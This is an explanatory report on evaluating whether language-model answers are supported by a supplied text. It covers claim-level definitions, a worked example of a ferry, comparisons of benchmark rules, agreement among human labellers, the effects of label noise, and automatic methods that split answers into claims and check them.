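# Measuring unsupported claims and factuality drift when language models answer from a supplied text

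## What it means for an answer to be supported by a text

Language models often answer questions from a supplied text. A lawyer might paste in a contract and ask when it ends. A company's help system might fetch three pages of a manual and have the model answer a customer from those pages alone, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. In such cases the user wants to know what is in the document, not what else the model learned in training. Models mostly stick to the text, but an answer can also include a figure that appears nowhere in the document or reverse the meaning of something in it. These errors usually read as smoothly as the rest of the answer.

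The supplied text is the document, or set of passages, from which the model has to answer. A claim is one statement in the answer that a reader could check on its own. A claim is supported (many papers write "grounded") if it appears in the supplied text or follows from it. Otherwise it is unsupported, either because the text contradicts it or because the text gives no basis for it. Faithfulness is the agreement of an answer with the text. Checking by hand is slow and expensive, so most evaluations use a checker, which is any automatic method for deciding whether a claim or a whole answer is supported. A judge is a checker that is itself a general language model working from written instructions.

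Nearly all the difficulty sits in the words "follows from it".

### Faithful and true are different things

Researchers use "factuality" for two abilities. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of four tests from Google, separate factuality with respect to a given context from factuality with respect to general world knowledge, and their scores show how far the two can come apart. OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% of their closed-book questions right, fourth best of the fifteen models in the comparison, and scored 36.2% on answering from a document, second worst. GPT-5 mini went the other way, with 16.0% from memory and 58.3% from a document. (The document score also counts an answer as wrong if it dodges the user's request, so it is not a pure measure of faithfulness.)

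A claim can be true without being faithful to the supplied text, or the reverse. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A model that answers "water is odorless" is right about water but unfaithful to the passage, while a model that repeats the mistake counts as fully faithful. Scoring answers this way seems perverse for water, but much less so for a contract or a company's own sales figures, where the user is asking about the document itself and general knowledge can't replace it.

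Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object in *HALLUHARD* that this sort of test measures instruction following as much as anything else. A model fails when it cannot keep to the supplied text on request, and they doubt that this reveals much about how prone the model is to making things up. The objection has some merit, since the model that wrote "water is odorless" stated a true fact. But it matters little to the lawyer with the contract why the answer contains an extra clause. The objection matters more when a score changes between versions of a model, because the new version may be worse at following instructions without being more prone to making things up.

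### Contradictions and additions

The usual names for the two kinds of unsupported claim, intrinsic and extrinsic errors, come from summarization research. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by automatic systems and some by BBC journalists. In their scheme, an intrinsic error misuses the document's own material, while an extrinsic error adds material that a reader could not infer from the document. Paraphrases do not count as errors.

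One of the articles covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A system wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because Khan and the office both appear in the article, but nothing in it indicates that he is a former mayor. Another system dated the election to 2016, which is correct but extrinsic because the year doesn't appear in the article.

"Intrinsic" did not originally mean "contradicts the text", and "extrinsic" did not mean "false", but later work has narrowed both terms. Bao and colleagues use "intrinsic" only for claims that the passage contradicts, and "extrinsic" only for additions that are neither inferable from the passage nor factual, so the 2016 date would not count as extrinsic. Rates of extrinsic errors from two papers may therefore measure different things, and the terms "contradictions" and "additions" are safer.

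Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether true additions are errors, but favoured tolerating them where they make a better summary. Even among the journalists' own sentences, 76.9% contained something that the article did not support. The journalists presumably drew on knowledge of their subject. The models of 2020 lacked that knowledge, and more than nine in ten of their extrinsic additions were false.

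That assumption is no longer safe. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by newer models. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences contradicted the document or made something up, and another 16% were labelled "not sure". Across the whole dataset, almost all the sentences with that label are correct but need outside knowledge to confirm. An evaluator's policy on true additions can therefore affect GPT-5's score more than the model's outright errors do.

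The same paper gives the most exact definitions available. In them, D is the document, s is a sentence of the answer, and E is knowledge of the world outside the document. D ⊨ s means that D logically implies s, and ¬s is the negation of s.

- Explicitly supported: D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D.
- Implicitly supported: D ⊨ s, but some part of s has no such equivalent.
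- Contradicting: D ⊨ ¬s.
- Fabricated: D implies neither s nor ¬s, and D together with E does not imply s either.
- Out-dependent: D alone does not imply s, but D together with E does.

Two further labels cover sentences with no factual content and sentences whose label depends on how one reads them. A paraphrase can be explicitly supported because knowledge of the language does not count as part of E. The paper's example of the out-dependent class comes from a golf article in which Jack Nicklaus collects a sixth green jacket. A model wrote that Nicklaus had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call that a paraphrase because the Masters winner receives a green jacket, but other readers would have to look it up.

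### Six claims about a ferry

An invented passage shows where the hard cases fall. The lake is real, the boat is not.

> The Lake Garda ferry Aurora carried 41,200 passengers in 2023 and 46,300 in 2024. Its operator raised the adult fare from 4 to 5 euros in March 2024. That autumn the operator surveyed 300 commuters, and 186 of them preferred the new timetable to the old one. Storms forced the crew to cancel 19 sailings in January 2024, more than in any other month that year. The boat has run without public money since 2016, when the province withdrew its grant.

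A user asks how the Aurora has been doing, and a model answers with six claims:

1. The Aurora carried 46,300 passengers in 2024.
2. In January 2024 the crew called off 19 trips because of storms.
3. In 2023 and 2024 together the boat carried 87,500 passengers.
4. Lake Garda is the largest lake in Italy.
5. Passengers prefer the new timetable.
6. The province still pays the boat a grant.

Claim 1 restates the passage and claim 2 paraphrases it, so both are explicitly supported in the sense of Ding and colleagues. Claim 3 gives a sum, 87,500, that does not appear in the passage but must be correct if the passage is, so it is implicitly supported. If the model had added incorrectly and written 85,700, the claim would be unsupported, but Fan and colleagues would still not call it a hallucination, because they attribute faulty arithmetic to reasoning. Claim 4 is true, but it is out-dependent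 because the passage gives no basis for it.

Claim 5 is hard to classify. It extends a result for 186 of 300 commuters (62%) in one survey to passengers in general. Because it only broadens the scope of information in the passage, it counts as intrinsic under the 2020 definitions, even though nothing in the passage contradicts it. As a rule of thumb for such cases, Ding and colleagues tell judges that a sentence may be weaker or less certain than the document, but that they should consider calling it fabricated if any part of it is stronger. Claim 6 contradicts the passage.

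On an ordinary understanding of "follows from", then, claims 1 to 3 are supported and claims 4 to 6 are not.

### Three rules for the same answer

Not all evaluations use that ordinary understanding. Vectara, a company that sells tools for building and checking systems of this kind, runs a public leaderboard on which models summarize some 7,700 articles. Its prompt limits the model to the information in the passage and adds, "Do not infer." Taken literally, that rules out the sum. The ban is fairly new. The older prompt, which Ding and colleagues reused for their own summaries, also told models to stick to the passage but did not forbid inference, so it would have allowed the same correct sum.

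The ban applies to the model that writes the summary. A separately trained checker scores the summary, and Vectara describes no step that makes this checker treat a valid inference as an error, so a model could break the ban by including claim 3 without lowering its score.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test. It pairs a document with a user's request, and an answer passes only if each of its claims is grounded in the prompt or does "not require grounding". The judge instructions confine this exemption to sentences such as opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers, so "Hope that helps!" would pass. For two of the three judges, the instructions also rule out world knowledge unless it is "truly trivial". Claim 4, which gives the size of Lake Garda, conveys information, so it needs grounding and lacks it, unless a lenient judge finds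 it trivial enough.

The sum should also pass. Those instructions require an excerpt that fully implies the sentence, but they let the judge combine excerpts, so the two yearly figures are enough. Such cases will be rare because the people who wrote the test requests were told to avoid mathematical reasoning.

*FaithBench*, by Bao and colleagues, adds two labels to "consistent" and "unwanted". "Benign" is for a clear addition that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports and that a reader would accept or welcome, and "questionable" is for cases on which people may reasonably differ. Claim 4 is benign almost by definition. Claim 5 is probably questionable. It could also be unwanted, but the paper's extrinsic category requires that a claim not be factual, and nobody knows what the Aurora's passengers in general think. The label for the sum is not entirely certain either, because the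 definition of "benign" mentions logical reasoning while the definition of an extrinsic error leaves out whatever a reader can infer. Ding and colleagues criticize the two added labels as subjective and hard to apply consistently, and the ferry example supports that criticism.

| Claim | Ordinary reading | Vectara (instruction to the model) | Jacovi and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
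| 1. Restatement | Supported | Allowed | Supported | Consistent |
| 2. Paraphrase | Supported | Allowed | Supported | Consistent |
| 3. Sum | Supported | Forbidden | Supported | Consistent, arguably benign |
| 4. True addition | Unsupported | Forbidden | Unsupported, unless trivial | Benign |
| 5. Overgeneralization | Unsupported | Forbidden | Unsupported | Questionable or unwanted |
| 6. Contradiction | Unsupported | Forbidden | Unsupported | Unwanted |

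Only claims 1, 2 and 6 clearly get the same verdict under every rule. The sum changes status under Vectara's instruction. The fact about the lake moves into the grey area under the FaithBench labels, and the claim about the timetable may too. The FACTS exemption doesn't clearly change the status of any of the six. Choices like these can change how models rank. On the deliberately hard cases in *FaithBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted errors counted and joint seventh when the two grey labels counted too. "Supported" therefore means supported under a particular evaluation's stated rule, and a rate is hard to interpret without that rule.

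The unsupported rate can be the share of claims that are unsupported or the share of answers that contain at least one unsupported claim. On the ordinary reading, the ferry answer has an unsupported rate of 50% by claims and 100% by answers. The two rates can also differ widely for good models. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, an answer with 20 claims has a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of containing at least one unsupported claim. Independence is a simplification, though perhaps a tolerable one for short summaries, since Ding and colleagues found that an unfaithful sentence did little to predict whether the next would be unfaithful. A model that starts writing longer answers will have a higher unsupported rate by answers even if its claims are exactly as reliable as before.

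A model abstains when it declines to answer or replies that the text does not contain the answer. Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate and publishes alongside it the share of articles that each model summarized. Jacovi and colleagues count an answer that fails to address the request as inaccurate, so a cautious model does better under Vectara's policy than under theirs.

### A stray error and a lasting change

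Besides whether one answer agrees with one text, anyone who relies on a model over months will want to know whether the model is getting worse. A single bad answer is poor evidence either way, because a second run of the same model (a run is one pass over the test set) will give some different answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites figures from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023. When the same version was asked the same thing again, its answers disagreed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Those tests did not measure faithfulness, but there is no reason to think that faithfulness doesn't also vary between runs.

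Suppose a model's answer restores the Aurora's grant, without support from the text, in one run out of twenty. This is a one-off error, meaning an unsupported claim that the same version seldom repeats on the same input. If the next version makes this error in fifteen runs out of twenty, and makes similar errors about other documents that the old version handled well, that looks like factuality drift. Factuality drift is a lasting change between versions in the rate or kind of unsupported claims on the same inputs, beyond run-to-run noise and not caused by a change in the test.

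The definition includes "kind" because two versions can both have 5% of their claims unsupported, even though the old version's were harmless facts about lakes and the new version's are contradictions. It includes the clause about the test because evaluators change their tools. Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts and general approach of the earlier FACTS Grounding test but replaced the judge models and revised their instructions, so a model's score could move between the two tests even if the model had not changed. The definition also covers the whole set of inputs. A new version can have many negative flips, which are test items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, with no change in its overall rate if it fixes as many items as it breaks.

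"Factuality drift" is not a standard term, and related terms are used inconsistently. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, uses "version drift" for changes in how a provider serves an unchanged model, such as new safety filters or default settings, and "product drift" for cases where another model takes over the name or the old one disappears. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) applies "version drift" to differences between successive releases, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, which Facchini would call product drift. In this report, factuality drift covers both situations, and a version is whatever produces the answers at a given time, whether or not its name has changed.

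The term "drift" is also used for changes that occur while the model stays the same. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) studies "semantic drift", in which a model starts a long answer with correct facts and then moves to incorrect ones. Its measure finds the point that best separates the correct facts from the incorrect ones, then averages the share of correct facts before that point and the share of incorrect facts after it. Llama 2 70B scored 0.78 when writing biographies from memory, where 1 is a perfect split and about 0.5 means no clear order. *Citation Drift* (Ram, 2025) tracks references that change, disappear or become fabricated over a conversation, and Fan and colleagues likewise find more hallucinations in later turns, as early mistakes lead to later ones. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies how tests become outdated as facts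 in the world change. It found that a considerable portion of the items in five popular factuality tests were out of date, so a model with current knowledge can be marked wrong for a correct answer. Tests of faithfulness largely avoid this problem because they judge answers against the supplied text, however old it is.

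## How people label support, and where they disagree

Developers test an automatic checker by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same answers. Mistakes in those labels distort the checker's reported accuracy and any unsupported rate that depends on the checker. Such mistakes are common because labellers disagree about what the rule is and overlook errors they would acknowledge on a second look.

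### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used labelling procedure called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A rater first reads the model's answer without the source and decides whether all of it is understandable. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album, and then how old Harrison was when it came out. "He was 25 years old" passes, because the conversation makes clear who "he" is. "The band was The Beatles" fails, because nobody has mentioned a band. Raters don't see the source at this stage because it would help them fill in gaps the model left.

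The rater then sees the source and puts "according to the source" in front of the fully spelled-out claim, as in "according to the source, George Harrison was 25 when 'Wonderwall Music' came out." If the source gives Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), that sentence is true, even though the rater has to subtract the dates. Formally, a claim is attributable if a "generic hearer" would affirm the sentence with a chosen level of confidence. The whole answer fails if any part of it is unsupported, or if its wording or missing context makes it misleading.

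Real raters may not have the background knowledge expected of a generic hearer. In one of the paper's examples, the source gives the running times of three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The running times do add up to 558 minutes, but a rater also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad did the rating, after a pilot in which they had to justify each verdict in writing. Five judged each answer, and the majority decided. (*Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) uses the same procedure with three raters, so two votes decide.) Even experienced raters needed more than four minutes to rate a news summary.

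Raw agreement flatters raters when most answers are fine. If 90% of answers are supported, two people who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 − D/E, where D is the disagreement that occurred and E is the disagreement one would expect by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Rashkin and colleagues report both figures for four tasks:

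| Task | Understandable: pairs agreeing | Understandable: alpha | Attributable: pairs agreeing | Attributable: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| Questions in a conversation | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Chat based on Wikipedia | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| Descriptions of tables | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

These figures are respectable, but they measure only agreement among the raters. Two of the authors also labelled 50 examples from each of two tasks and compared their consensus with the raters' verdicts. On attribution, alpha fell to 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for conversational questions. Alpha was −0.04, no better than chance, on whether a summary was understandable. The authors were usually stricter. In a typical case, the source says that "mayer" founded a charity, and the answer credits John Mayer. The raters accepted this, but the authors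 thought the source left some doubt about which Mayer it meant.

### Grey cases

AIS raters have to answer yes or no, but for *FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues let labellers record doubt and sought material that would cause it. They ran five automatic checkers, including GPT-4o as a judge, on summaries by ten models from Vectara's leaderboard. A summary counted as challenging if the checkers disagreed about it. The team kept passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging, then removed garbled passages and some that required knowledge of European sports terms. The version published in 2025 has 75 passages and 750 summaries. It is larger than the preprint, and its rankings differ slightly.

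Eleven people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled the summaries. Two or three of them read each summary, marked every doubtful stretch of text and gave it a label. Their instructions illustrate "questionable" with a train that is 2 hours 45 minutes late in the passage and "almost 3 hours" late in the summary. In the example for "benign", the passage gives the price of Tesla's Model S and the summary adds that Tesla makes the car. In one example for "unwanted", someone orders a pizza in the passage and the summary calls it yummy. In another, the passage states that people once believed the Earth was flat and the summary states that it was flat.

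Each summary gets the worst label given to any part of it, with "questionable" ranked as worse than "benign". The published rates work out to 424 unwanted summaries (57%), 77 questionable (10%), 74 benign (10%) and 175 consistent (23%). So the verdict on one summary in five depends on how an evaluator treats the "questionable" and "benign" labels. That share would presumably be lower for ordinary summaries, since Bao and colleagues picked these for their difficulty.

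The labellers first worked alone, and their alpha was as low as 0. They then discussed their differences, though no one had to change a label. Afterwards alpha was 0.749 for the consistent and unwanted classes, 0.679 with "benign" as a third class, and 0.582 with "questionable" as the third class and "benign" merged into "consistent". These figures look similar to those for AIS, but the discussion makes them easier to achieve. The labels have still become a reference point, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reuses them for a judge called FaithJudge.

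Careful specialists disagree a lot, and the need for outside knowledge may explain more of this than ambiguous wording does. Ding and colleagues labelled summaries of many of the same passages and found that about 8% of sentences needed outside knowledge to confirm, while fewer than 1% were ambiguously worded. They also list FaithBench labels that they consider wrong, but not all of their corrections are convincing. In one passage, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which a summary changes to Syrian airspace. Every FaithBench labeller called this unwanted. Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous, although Turkey is unlikely to have warned a jet to leave Syrian airspace.

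A written rule can settle much of the doubt about outside knowledge. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) wrote one in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* for TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 labelled answers to questions about supplied texts. Their raters could look up general terms and concepts on the internet, but not facts about specific people, dates or events. If an article mentions Pete Docter without giving a job title, an answer that calls him the chief creative officer of Pixar is unsupported. The rule leaves some cases open, such as whether a green jacket is a general concept or a fact about one tournament, but far fewer than telling raters to use common sense would.

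### Errors that people overlook

Even with a clear rule, raters can mislabel a claim because they miss the relevant sentence. This is a particular risk in TRIVIA+, whose supplied texts average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000, compared with an average of 1,300 in RAGTruth, an earlier dataset of the same kind. After two rounds of training, the 18 raters were individually right about 77% of the time. When two raters agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been at least 92%, so raters must have made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict.

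Chen and colleagues dealt with this by collecting more votes. In the first round, two raters labelled each sentence, and when raters disagreed, the team added two more, then another two. For the rest of the data, they dropped the weakest raters and used three per answer. Agreement among three votes was still only 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure much like alpha. Automatic detectors also scored lower on longer texts. An LLM judge had an F1 (a combined measure of how many errors a detector finds and how many of its alarms are right) of 0.72 on texts of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 on longer ones. Part of that drop may have occurred because unfaithful answers were rarer for the longer texts, which tends to lower F1 by itself.

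People seem to miss errors more often than they mark errors that aren't there. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the labels on two older sets of news summaries, 235 in QAGS-C and 1,600 in SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the summaries first. Two of the authors then reviewed cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. They changed 22 labels in QAGS-C, 16 from supported to unsupported and 6 the other way, and 78 in SummEval, 56 to unsupported and 22 to supported. Across both sets, 72 of the 100 changes were errors that the original labellers had apparently missed.

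There are reasons to discount this a little. The reviewers saw each model's explanation before deciding, and reading a plausible account of what is wrong with a summary makes people more likely to agree that something is wrong. Atasoy and colleagues accept that this may have influenced the verdicts. The reviewers also had no written guidelines on what counts as a hallucination, so they used their own ideas, and they settled any remaining disagreement by a vote that included the two models' verdicts. Finally, the high overturn rates apply only to contested cases. The 22 changes in QAGS-C amount to 9% of its labels.

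Labellers often seem to pass a summary that is mostly right. Many datasets have a single label per summary, on the assumption that labellers fail a summary for one unsupported sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge every sentence and checked whether the human label followed the worst sentence or the average. On AggreFact-Other, a collection of summaries from several sources, the average predicted the human label better for all five models (a correlation of 0.24 against 0.19 for the largest). On two other datasets, it did so for three of the five models.

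These correlations are weak, and the margins of error overlap. The clearest gap is in a fourth dataset, HaluEval, but Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator, so it isn't good evidence about how people label support. A manual check is more persuasive. It covered sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labeled "faithful", and in the three datasets other than HaluEval, 37 of 51 were unsupported.

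### Does disagreement make the rate arbitrary?

An unsupported rate may reflect the labellers as much as the model. In *FaithBench*, 40% of GPT-4o's answers count as unsupported if only unwanted errors are included, and 67% if the grey labels are included too.

The usual reply is that a fixed written rule still allows comparison between versions, because a strict rule raises the rates of both the old and the new version and the difference between them is still informative. Rashkin and colleagues similarly hold that consistency between raters matters most for ranking models. Their results also show that the labels reflect real differences in support. Raters found 87% of a small language model's understandable answers attributable when it could see the source document, but only 22% for a version that had to answer without it, a gap too large to be explained by disputes about surnames.

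I think the reply works for large differences, and for small ones between versions that make the same kinds of error, but it is weaker when the kinds of error change. GPT-3.5-Turbo has a higher rate of unwanted summaries than GPT-4o (44% against 40%), but a lower rate if the grey labels also count (61% against 67%). A company that switched from the older model to the newer one would see an improvement under one fixed rule and a decline under the other. With 75 summaries per model, these differences of three or four summaries could be chance, but a larger test could produce the same reversal. Labelling contradictions, fabrications and true additions separately solves this problem, because an evaluator can then apply either rule to both versions afterwards.

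The reply also depends on labellers making the same mistakes about both versions. If people pass answers that are mostly right, they will judge a new version that puts one bad sentence among ten good ones more leniently than an old version that put one among three. Labelling each claim separately reduces this risk. It also helps to mix the two versions' answers and not tell the labellers which is which.

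### How label errors shrink a real difference

Suppose 4% of the old version's claims and 8% of the new version's are unsupported, and labellers get a random 10% of labels wrong. They then flag 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag 10% of the supported ones, so the measured rate for the old version is 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 13.2%. The same calculation for the new version gives 16.4%. The measured rate rises by only about a quarter even though the true rate has doubled.

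If the true rate is p and the share of wrong labels is e, the measured rate is e + (1 − 2e)p. The measured difference between two versions is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. The table's last column shows how many more claims an evaluator must label to detect the difference with the same statistical confidence, if claims are independent.

| Wrong labels | Old version | New version | Difference (points) | Claims needed |
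|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 4.0 | 1× |
| 5% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 3.6 | 2× |
| 10% | 13.2% | 16.4% | 3.2 | 3.5× |
| 15% | 17.8% | 20.6% | 2.8 | 5.6× |
| 23% | 25.2% | 27.3% | 2.2 | 12× |

The bottom row uses the error rate of a single TRIVIA+ rater, which is a good argument for paying for several.

Most of the damage comes from false alarms, because supported claims are so much more numerous. If labellers never raise a false alarm but miss 30% of the unsupported claims, the measured rates are 2.8% and 5.6%. Both are too low, yet the doubling is still plain. (An evaluator who knows how often each kind of mistake occurs can run the calculation backwards, which is the idea behind the correction for judge error.)

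To test the effect of bad labels directly, Chen and colleagues released four deliberately noisy label sets alongside the clean one. One set was labeled by a language model, which was right 74.9% of the time. The other three have 15% wrong labels, taken from the dissenting votes of particular raters, from dissenting votes picked at random, and from random flips. A judge built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74.9% on the clean labels and 66.4% on the randomly flipped ones, close to the 67.4% predicted by the arithmetic above. It scored 72.4% and 70.7% on the two sets with dissenting human votes. The drop is smaller there, probably because people make their mistakes on hard cases, where the judge was often wrong already.

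The labels from a language model had the opposite effect. A judge that also saw a few worked examples scored 73.8% on the clean labels and 93.0% on the model's labels, presumably because the model that produced those labels was similar to the judge and had a similar prompt. An evaluator with only the model's labels would have overestimated the judge's score by 19.2 percentage points.

Noise in training labels did less harm. It lowered a fine-tuned detector's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, while the scores of judges that used only a few labelled examples hardly changed. Random label flips hurt the fine-tuned detector as much as realistic noise did, although the paper's introduction identifies only the realistic kinds as harmful.

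Random labelling errors at a constant rate can hide a change between versions but will not, on average, create one. Errors whose rate depends on the version can create a false change. Suppose both versions have a true rate of unsupported claims of 4%, but labellers wrongly flag 1% of the old version's supported claims and 4% of the new version's, perhaps because its phrasing is further from the source. The measured rates are then 5.0% and 7.8%, so the new version appears much worse even though it is equally faithful.

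## Splitting an answer into claims and checking them with trained models

People give more reliable verdicts when they label each claim separately, but few teams can afford to have them do this for every new version of a model. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 per short biography to check each claim. Automatic methods follow much the same procedure. They split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so it makes sense on its own, find the relevant part of the supplied text, decide whether that part entails the claim, and combine the verdicts into a score.

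### From prose to a score

Suppose a model had put the six claims about the Aurora into three sentences:

> The Aurora carried 46,300 passengers in 2024 on Lake Garda, Italy's largest lake, although the crew called off 19 trips that January because of storms. It carried 87,500 in 2023 and 2024 together. Passengers prefer the new timetable, and the province still pays the boat a grant.

A checker that judged whole sentences would have to fail the first one because of the lake, although its other two claims are supported. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore based their score on the "atomic fact", a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for evaluating retrieval-augmented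 generation, uses a language model to do the splitting. It prompts the model to write "one or more statements from each sentence", which should turn the ferry answer back into six claims.

After splitting an answer, the program has to add any missing details so that a checker can judge each claim alone. "It carried 87,500 in 2023 and 2024 together" needs the boat's name, the Aurora, and "the crew called off 19 trips that January" needs the year, 2024.

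A program can easily find the relevant part of a five-sentence passage. For a long contract, it usually cuts the text into pieces and compares the claim with each. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which introduced a small model trained for this kind of checking, counts a claim as supported if at least one document supports it by itself. The rule works for the 87,500 passengers because both yearly figures are in the same sentence. If they were in two annual reports, neither report alone would support the sum, and the checker would reject a correct claim.

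Deciding whether a text supports a claim is known as textual entailment or natural language inference. Given a text and a claim, a model chooses between entailment, contradiction and neutral, where neutral means that the text neither entails nor contradicts the claim. The ferry passage entails claims 1 to 3 and contradicts claim 6. Claims 4 (the largest lake) and 5 (passengers prefer the timetable) are neutral. Most checkers merge contradiction and neutral into "unsupported".

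As with human labels, there is no settled rule for how much outside knowledge a reader may use. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, adopt a definition under which a text entails a claim if the text plus some background knowledge implies it, and the background knowledge alone does not. A text saying that boiling water spilled on Max's hand entails that the water was hotter than 80 degrees. It doesn't entail that water boils at 100 degrees, because background knowledge alone implies that. The claim about the size of Lake Garda fails for the same reason. The claim that Jack Nicklaus won the Masters six times, which Ding and colleagues classed as dependent on outside knowledge, would pass if the meaning of a green jacket counts as common knowledge.

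For the last step, Es and colleagues define faithfulness as

F = |V| / |S|

where S is the set of claims in the answer and V is the set of those that the checker found supported. The ferry answer scores 3/6, or 0.5, and its unsupported rate by claims is 1 − F.

Min and colleagues introduced this fraction in *FActScore*, where they applied it to biographies of 183 people and used Wikipedia as the source. A model's score is the average of the fraction over the prompts it answered. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, excluding the 14.2% of prompts on which it abstained. Averaging over answers can give a different result from pooling all the claims. If one answer has two claims, one of them unsupported, and another has 18 claims, all supported, the average over answers is 75%, but 95% of the pooled claims are supported. A model version that makes its mistakes in short answers will score lower when averaged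 over answers than when its claims are pooled.

The definition weights every claim equally, so a harmless unsupported remark about a lake lowers the score as much as a false statement about a grant. It also measures only precision, so an answer that repeats one figure from the document and omits everything the user needed scores 100%.

Es and colleagues tested their version on 50 questions about recent Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question once with the page and once without it, and two people chose the more faithful answer. The claim-based score agreed with their choice 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT rated the answers out of ten and 54% when it chose between them directly. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because one answer in each pair was written without the page. Answers from two versions of the same model, both given the page, would differ much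 less.

Other tools use the name "faithfulness" for a different fraction. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, which penalizes only claims that contradict the text. Answers written with retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while answers written without passages scored 0.978 because they had no text to contradict. Five of the six ferry claims would pass under such a rule.

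### How splitting goes wrong

If a claim still contains several assertions after splitting, the supported ones can hide the unsupported one. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary which states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert disagrees only about labour and accepts the excuse about the weather. Only one of the sentence's four claims is wrong, the one about experts and the weather. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a compound claim that correctly states two effects of a gene variant on neurons and then adds that the variant causes certain cells to degenerate. The checker accepted the whole claim but rejected the part about degeneration when given that part alone. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern among its own system's errors, where the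 splitter left complex statements whole and the checker accepted them on partial evidence.

Splitting too finely, by contrast, loses qualifiers. Suppose an answer correctly states that most of the 300 commuters in the survey preferred the new timetable. If the splitter writes "Commuters preferred the new timetable", it turns a supported claim into an overgeneralization, and the checker will count the overgeneralization as the model's error. Dropping a qualifier can also hide an error. If the answer wrongly put the 19 cancellations in December and the splitter dropped the month, the remaining claim would pass.

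*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a conflict between isolating facts and making them understandable alone, because restoring the context puts back some of what the splitting removed. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to the fact they modify. Its manual inspection of another splitter, VeriScore, found that the rewritten claims were easy to understand alone but sometimes added information that was not in the original answer.

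A good model seems to make few gross mistakes when splitting an answer into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 automatically extracted claims from 15 answers. All but one were true to the answer, 13 needed more context, and the model had missed three claims. They did not check whether each claim contained only one assertion, so these figures don't cover the problem of compound claims.

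### Smaller pieces

Even claims that look atomic often contain more than one assertion. Cattan and colleagues discuss an article about a man who died during a measles epidemic. Doctors confirmed that he had measles but could not determine whether it killed him, and an inquest was due to open the following Tuesday. A model's one-sentence summary contained the assertions that measles had killed the man, that the inquest had already been opened and adjourned, and that the post-mortem had failed to establish "how he got the illness".

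Following the FActScore instructions, GPT-4o split the summary into five claims, and only one, that a post-mortem took place, is supported. Another claim, "The man died of measles", is unsupported. The man did die, so the label "unsupported" doesn't show which part of the claim is wrong.

Their method, QASemConsistency, instead breaks a sentence into question-answer pairs. Each pair links a verb, or a noun that describes an event, to one of its participants or circumstances. "Who died? A man" is supported, but "How did someone die? From measles" is not. The paper lists twelve pairs for this summary, seven of which are supported. The same sentence therefore scores 58% with this method and 20% with the other, although nobody disagrees about what is wrong with it. If an evaluator changes the splitter between two versions of a model, faithfulness can appear to change greatly.

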